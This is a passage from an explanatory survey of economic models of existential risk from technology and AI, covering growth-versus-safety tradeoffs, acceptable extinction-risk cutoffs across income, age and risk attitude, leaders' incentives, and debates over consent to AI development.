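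In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival modestly, from 65% to 65.7%.

### The growth rate that minimises risk

The December 2025 version combines both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety, so there is no tradeoff. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate is positive whenever there is any state risk.

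A positive growth rate could still be much lower than today's. Suppose 10% growth brings a transition risk of 0.5% a year, in line with the experts' estimate, and this risk rises with the square of the growth rate. The table shows the total risk over the time it takes technology to improve tenfold, for two levels of state risk, assuming safety policy doesn't change.

| Growth rate | State risk 0.1% a year | State risk 0.01% a year |
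|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 16% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 13% | 3.4% |
| 4.5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 13% | 11% |

With the higher state risk, 4.5% growth is safest, and 10% is no more dangerous than 2%. With the lower one, the safest rate is only 1.4%, and 10% growth more than triples the risk compared with 2%. The authors assume the current level is 0.1% a year. That often-quoted figure comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work, but nobody has measured the actual level.

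The result also depends on how transition risk responds to speed. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the annual transition risk, the total risk over a given stretch of progress is the same at any speed, as in Jones's models. Going faster lowers that total if the annual risk less than doubles and raises it if the annual risk more than doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a planner who is already paying for safety can tolerate a much steeper response, because faster progress leads the planner to buy more protection. With β = 2 and γ = 2, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as the annual risk rises more slowly than the cube of the pace.

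That result assumes that the same safety effort can cover many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new viruses does. The assumption doesn't hold for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

### If most of AI's danger comes from progress

The case for speed is weaker for AI if the main danger lies in building systems whose behaviour nobody yet understands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that stopping completely is safest when all risk is transition risk. In *Existential risk and economic growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, a reader similarly argued that if growth halted for 1,000 years, the annual risk might fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

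2PM, a business blog, goes too far when it reads the paper as proof that zero growth is never the safe option once risk exists. Any permanent state risk makes catastrophe certain over an infinite future, but if that risk is tiny, stagnation could be safer than rapid progress for many thousands of years. Natural dangers such as asteroids probably carry an annual extinction risk below 1 in 870,000.

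Slowing down doesn't by itself remove transition risk, though, because the same dangerous steps still come later. The benefit of delay depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If an AI company follows the plan described earlier, doing safety research first and development later, the chance falls to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than the scenario's central estimate.

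This doesn't contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who study a change in the speed of all technology together. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any general change of pace. Their result is therefore an argument against halting all growth, and it applies much less to delaying only the most dangerous AI systems.

### Thorstad's criticism and the reply

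The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the earlier model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model, consumption causes the danger, and society reduces it by moving workers and scientists into a safety sector. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that this differs from Jones's model of life-saving research, where growth only competes with safety for resources. In Aschenbrenner's model, larger economies face greater annual risks, but faster growth can still be safer overall because society can afford protection sooner.

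In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that the greatest dangers, such as rogue AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. Consumption is an output of the economy and technology is an input, so a result for one need not hold for the other. Safety work can also create new dangers. For example, someone could use the technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth to send one towards it.

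Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to his criticism. The first objection no longer applies, because the annual risk now depends directly on the level of technology. The second remains largely open, because they assume that giving up enough consumption always lowers the risk (with β greater than α), and the asteroid example is a reason to doubt that.

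Thorstad also argues that a period of high danger gives us a strong reason to protect the distant future only if the period is short and great safety follows. In his example, the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterward. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century of life if it lasts 20 centuries.

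The danger passes more slowly in the new simulation. The annual risk peaks at about 0.18%, or 16% per century. Under the model's equations, the risk then takes about 1,200 years to fall to 0.1% per century. Wealth makes long-term survival possible in this model, but the danger lasts much longer than the phrase "time of perils" may suggest.

### When nobody is in charge of safety

Both Jones's spending model and the Kuznets curve assume a decision-maker who weighs the whole danger against the whole cost of reducing it. In practice, governments and companies would each bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe and can hope that others will pay to prevent it. Thorstad therefore expects countries to spend too little on safety, and short election cycles make this worse.

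Competition between countries can cancel the effect of wealth on safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another copy of the same online discussion, argues that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however high their consumption. Growing richer makes them value safety more, but a country that stopped alone would still risk being conquered.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong if safety doesn't respond to growth. Suppose protection improves on a fixed schedule, so that the annual risk after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of lasting survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, that chance is zero, because society reaches each level of technology sooner, when protection is weaker.

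They think slower growth would be safer overall only if policy failed severely and for a long time. A lasting failure seems quite possible when rival countries and companies are racing to build AI. Jones raises the same problem and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would make developers pay for some of the danger they impose on others, but if only one country adopted it, companies could move the work elsewhere.

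## Whose attitude to risk the calculation uses

In Jones's model, everyone has the same consumption, γ and mortality rate. Real people differ in all three, so a risk that suits the average person may be far too high for some and too low for others. A few politicians and company heads will probably decide how much risk to take, and they may not share the average person's attitude to risk.

### Rich and poor

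The next table applies Jones's formulas to people at different levels of consumption. The annual risk is the highest risk per year at which they would start running an AI that brings 10% growth. The one-off risk is the most they would accept to get 10% growth instead of 2%.

| Consumption (US average = 1) | v, γ = 1 | Annual risk, γ = 1 | One-off risk, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 | Annual risk, γ = 2 | One-off risk, γ = 2 |
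|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.9% | 39% | 2.5 | 4.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.7% | 36% | 6.0 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.4% | 32% | 27 | 0.37% | 1.2% |

With log utility, income makes little difference to the risk a person would accept. With γ = 2, the poorest person in the table would accept an annual risk almost 11 times as high as the richest. Jones expects the same pattern within the United States, with people on low incomes more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living.

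The order would reverse if the dollar value of a year of life rose more slowly than consumption. With the elasticity of 0.55 from surveys in richer countries, the person at half the average would accept an annual risk of 1.2%, and the person at four times the average 3.1%.

Inequality also changes how much risk the planner should accept. Suppose γ is 2, half the population consumes half the average, and the other half consumes one and a half times the average. The poorer half would accept an annual risk of 4.0%, and the richer half would accept 1.1%. A planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept 2.4%, compared with 1.7% if everyone consumed the average, because the same percentage growth adds more utility for the poorer half. But if all the extra consumption went to the richer half, the planner would accept only 0.8%, and the poorer half would have no reason to accept any risk.

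### The old and the sick

People with few years left to live have less to lose from an AI catastrophe and more to lose from waiting. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately, with 1,400 years of life for survivors, to never launching it. If later years are discounted at 3%, someone who can expect another 60 years would accept an extinction risk of 34%. The acceptable risk rises to 76% for someone with ten years left and 94% for someone with two.

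The same people disagree about delay. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% today. Without discounting, a one-year delay is worthwhile for someone with 60 years left to live if it lowers the risk to about 19%. For someone with ten years left, it would have to lower the risk to about 12%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds a moral argument for an early launch. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, the interests of the old, the sick and the poor should count for more, and these people gain most from it. Although poor countries have younger populations, Bostrom argues that shorter lifespans leave the poor with fewer remaining years, on average, than the rich.

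Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug that would let them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far, which counts against the objection that the old have already had more than their share of life. He also thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a slower launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want a faster one for hers.

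The argument for haste assumes that treatments will arrive in time. If they reached people only 20 years after the launch, someone with ten years left would accept a risk of 19% and someone with 60 years left 17%, so the difference would nearly disappear. Someone with two years left would accept almost no risk, because they would almost certainly die before benefiting. The poor might face a similar problem if treatments reached rich countries first.

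### Political leaders and company heads

Growiec and Prettner expect a few individuals, such as political leaders and the heads of leading AI companies, to decide whether to deploy transformative AI. Judging by their public appearances and careers, these people seem exceptionally tolerant of existential risk. Growiec and Prettner therefore treat γ above 1 as the right assumption for a planner acting on everyone's behalf, and γ of 1 or below as a rough way to represent what may happen. By their figures, the accepted risk rises from 0.28% at γ = 1.5 to 45% at γ = 1.

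Public appearances are weak evidence about anyone's γ. Company heads also tend to be rich, which should make them more cautious in Jones's model. Someone who consumes 100 times the average would accept an annual risk of only 0.014% with γ = 2, or 0.9% with log utility. If such a person goes ahead at a higher risk, they may have a low γ, or they may want something the model leaves out, such as glory or influence, which Bostrom mentions as possible motives.

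Competition could also lead cautious people to gamble, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. Suppose building an AI carries a 5% extinction risk, and a company thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will build it anyway. By holding back, the company lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, but gives up its chance of being first. So we can't infer a leader's γ from the decision to go ahead.

Heller and Nehama (2021) argue in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that evolution may favour a population with mixed attitudes to shared risk, in which γ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Their γ concerns numbers of offspring, so it can't be put directly into Jones's formulas. But if attitudes to consumption varied as widely, the average γ would be a poor guide to a particular leader's choices.

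Leaders might try to follow other people's preferences instead of their own. Ballyk (2025), in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, tested this in an experiment where one person made risky choices that also affected another. Over a third of the decision-makers took the other person's attitude to risk into account, but they tended to favour attitudes similar to their own.

Another problem is that each decision-maker may consider only one gamble at a time. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release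 carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A planner with γ = 2 who cared only about consumption would accept at most three releases, because even unlimited consumption would justify a total risk of at most 7.1%. If several companies each apply their own limit, there may be no one tracking the total risk.

### Households that would block AI

AI could raise total output and still make many people poorer. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a household that can't buy a full share of AI's gains, because founders and early investors own much of the industry and some of the companies that will profit don't exist yet. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies, which partly insure it against losing income to AI. With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, this demand for insurance raises the price of AI shares to 26.5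 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

Chen then lets the household block AI by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. The household starts with 70% of all consumption. A singularity in this model raises total output by 50%, far less than the jump to infinite consumption in Jones's model. If humanity survives, the household has a 70% chance of receiving all of the output, which would more than double its consumption, and a 30% chance of its share halving, which would leave it 25% poorer. With γ = 10, the household blocks AI even though the good outcome is more likely. If it could buy shares in private AI companies, its consumption would rise by 50% in both outcomes, and it would let development continue.

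A γ of 10 is much higher than most of the evidence supports. Repeating the calculation with Chen's other inputs but no extinction risk shows that the household blocks AI only if γ is above about 9. Even if blocking AI cost nothing, γ would have to be above about 5. At γ = 2, the household blocks AI only if the chance of the good outcome is below about 30%. Unequal gains can therefore turn people with ordinary attitudes to risk against AI, but only if they are much more likely to lose than Chen assumes.

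A more serious problem is that Chen gives extinction a utility of zero but leaves out the positive constant that Jones adds, so the household would rather be extinct than alive. An AI system wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he acknowledges in the preface that the result about blocking AI holds only if there is no extinction risk.

Restoring the constant, with γ = 2 and v = 6, makes extinction the worst outcome, and the household blocks AI if more than about 2.5% of singularities would kill everyone. Chen assumes 5%, so an ordinary household would block AI after all. It would do so because AI endangers its life, not because other people own the technology.

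Taxes could solve the problem of unequal gains, though no transfer could compensate a household for extinction. In Chen's most extreme case, output rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. If the government taxed AI owners at 30% and gave the money to the household, its consumption would rise to 3.5 times the original level, even if 27% of the money were wasted.

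### When everyone dies at once

All the cutoffs so far treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

One reason to think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of people is that the population can recover from the deaths, whereas extinction also rules out future generations. If the missing share of the population shrinks by 3% a year, a planner who takes the total view and discounts welfare at 2% a year should consider the chance of extinction 2.5 times as bad.

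But counting future generations lowers Jones's cutoffs less than one might expect, because those generations would also enjoy the growth. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year, mortality is 1%, and γ is 2. If only existing people count, the cutoff for 10% growth is 4.9%. If future people count too, and births replace deaths, it falls to 3.5%. A planner who discounts the future by only 0.1% a year would accept a risk of at most 0.5%. With log utility, counting future people raises the cutoff, from 36% to 50% at the 1% discount rate.

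Evolution may also have made people more averse to shared risks than to separate ones. Growiec and Prettner take this argument from the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates it with two populations. In both, each person is equally likely to have a high or a low number of offspring, say 2 or 0.5. If each person's luck is separate, the population grows by 25% per generation and is about nine times as large after ten generations. If a single coin toss decides for everyone, good and bad generations cancel out, and the population doesn't grow in the long run. People who avoid shared risks should therefore leave more descendants.

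Taken literally, this argument would rule out any extinction risk that recurred every generation, however small, because the population would eventually die out. It has much less bearing on a gamble that humanity takes only once.

The result also depends on the biological assumptions. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Robatto and Szentes in which birth and death rates are the same at every age, and shared risk does no extra harm. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, show that when rates vary with age, shared risk to the fertility of young people can even speed up population growth. The result most relevant to extinction, from *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, is that sudden disasters make it advantageous to be especially averse to shared risk, but ordinary changes in birth and death rates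 do not.

Robson and Robalino also report an experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which people stacked up to 50 boxes and earned money for each one. A laser then fired at a random height, and anyone whose stack it hit earned nothing. People took less risk when the same laser and stack height also applied to 30 others. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Judging by the utility functions that fit their choices, people would accept a 40.0% chance of winning nothing to double a prize when playing alone, and 39.6% when the result applied to everyone. But a laboratory game for small sums can't show how much worse people consider extinction than winning nothing in a game.

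We can still work out what a heavier weight would do. Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2015) formally justify penalising policies that expose many people to the same risk. A simple way to add such a penalty to Jones's model is to count extinction as k times as bad as the welfare it destroys. The planner then accepts the gamble if the odds of extinction, δ/(1 − δ), are below the original limit divided by k. The table shows the cutoffs for 10% growth.

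| Weight on extinction (k) | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2, mortality also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 29% |
| 2 | 22% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

The last column matters most for Jones's conclusions because lower mortality raised his cutoffs so much. If extinction is ten times as bad as the loss of welfare it causes, the 29% cutoff falls to 3.9%. For a singularity with log utility, however, no finite weight changes the cutoff.

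Growiec and Prettner suggest that a special fear of extinction would simply raise the discount rate. In Jones's one-off gamble, that would make the planner less cautious, when such a fear should make the planner more cautious. With γ = 2, raising the effective discount rate from 2% to 3% increases the cutoff from 4.9% to 5.5%. In *The Paradox of Doom*, they argue that people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

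### Would people have to agree?

The evidence for v comes from the wages of workers who chose dangerous jobs, whereas most people facing a risk of extinction from AI have not chosen to take it. Häggström compares them to passengers in a taxi whose driver wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, though this driver asks the passengers first.

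Häggström's response to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. His earlier paper cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that the term "informed consent" should apply only when each person has a veto, since individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

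A majority might accept more risk than Jones's average person, because a few people consume far more than everyone else and most therefore consume less than the average. With γ = 2, someone who consumes 70% of the average would accept an annual risk of 2.6%, compared with 1.7% for the average person. Häggström guesses that people would be far more cautious. To test this, a survey would have to specify both the chance of extinction and what people would get in return, because general worry about AI can't be compared with a cutoff. Even then, the answers wouldn't measure γ alone, because, as Bostrom notes, people's preferences also reflect their beliefs about how dangerous AI is, their love for their families and their concern for future generations.

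The best reply to Häggström is that people haven't consented to the consequences of delay either. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and on that view, refusing to operate is also a choice that harms people.

But surgeons need a patient's consent even when an operation is clearly in the patient's interest, so the comparison supports Häggström's demand as much as Bostrom's case for speed. Also, one patient can refuse surgery without stopping others from having it. With superintelligence, going ahead and holding off both override somebody's wishes, which is a good reason to decide collectively instead of leaving the choice to a company or giving every individual a veto.

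Bostrom's reply does show that people could die while consent is sought. If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day of its launch, spending a year on a public decision would lose about as many existing lives as a 0.8% risk of extinction. Asking people first would cause no net loss of life if treatments took years to arrive, or if researchers used the year to lower the extinction risk by more than 0.8 percentage points.
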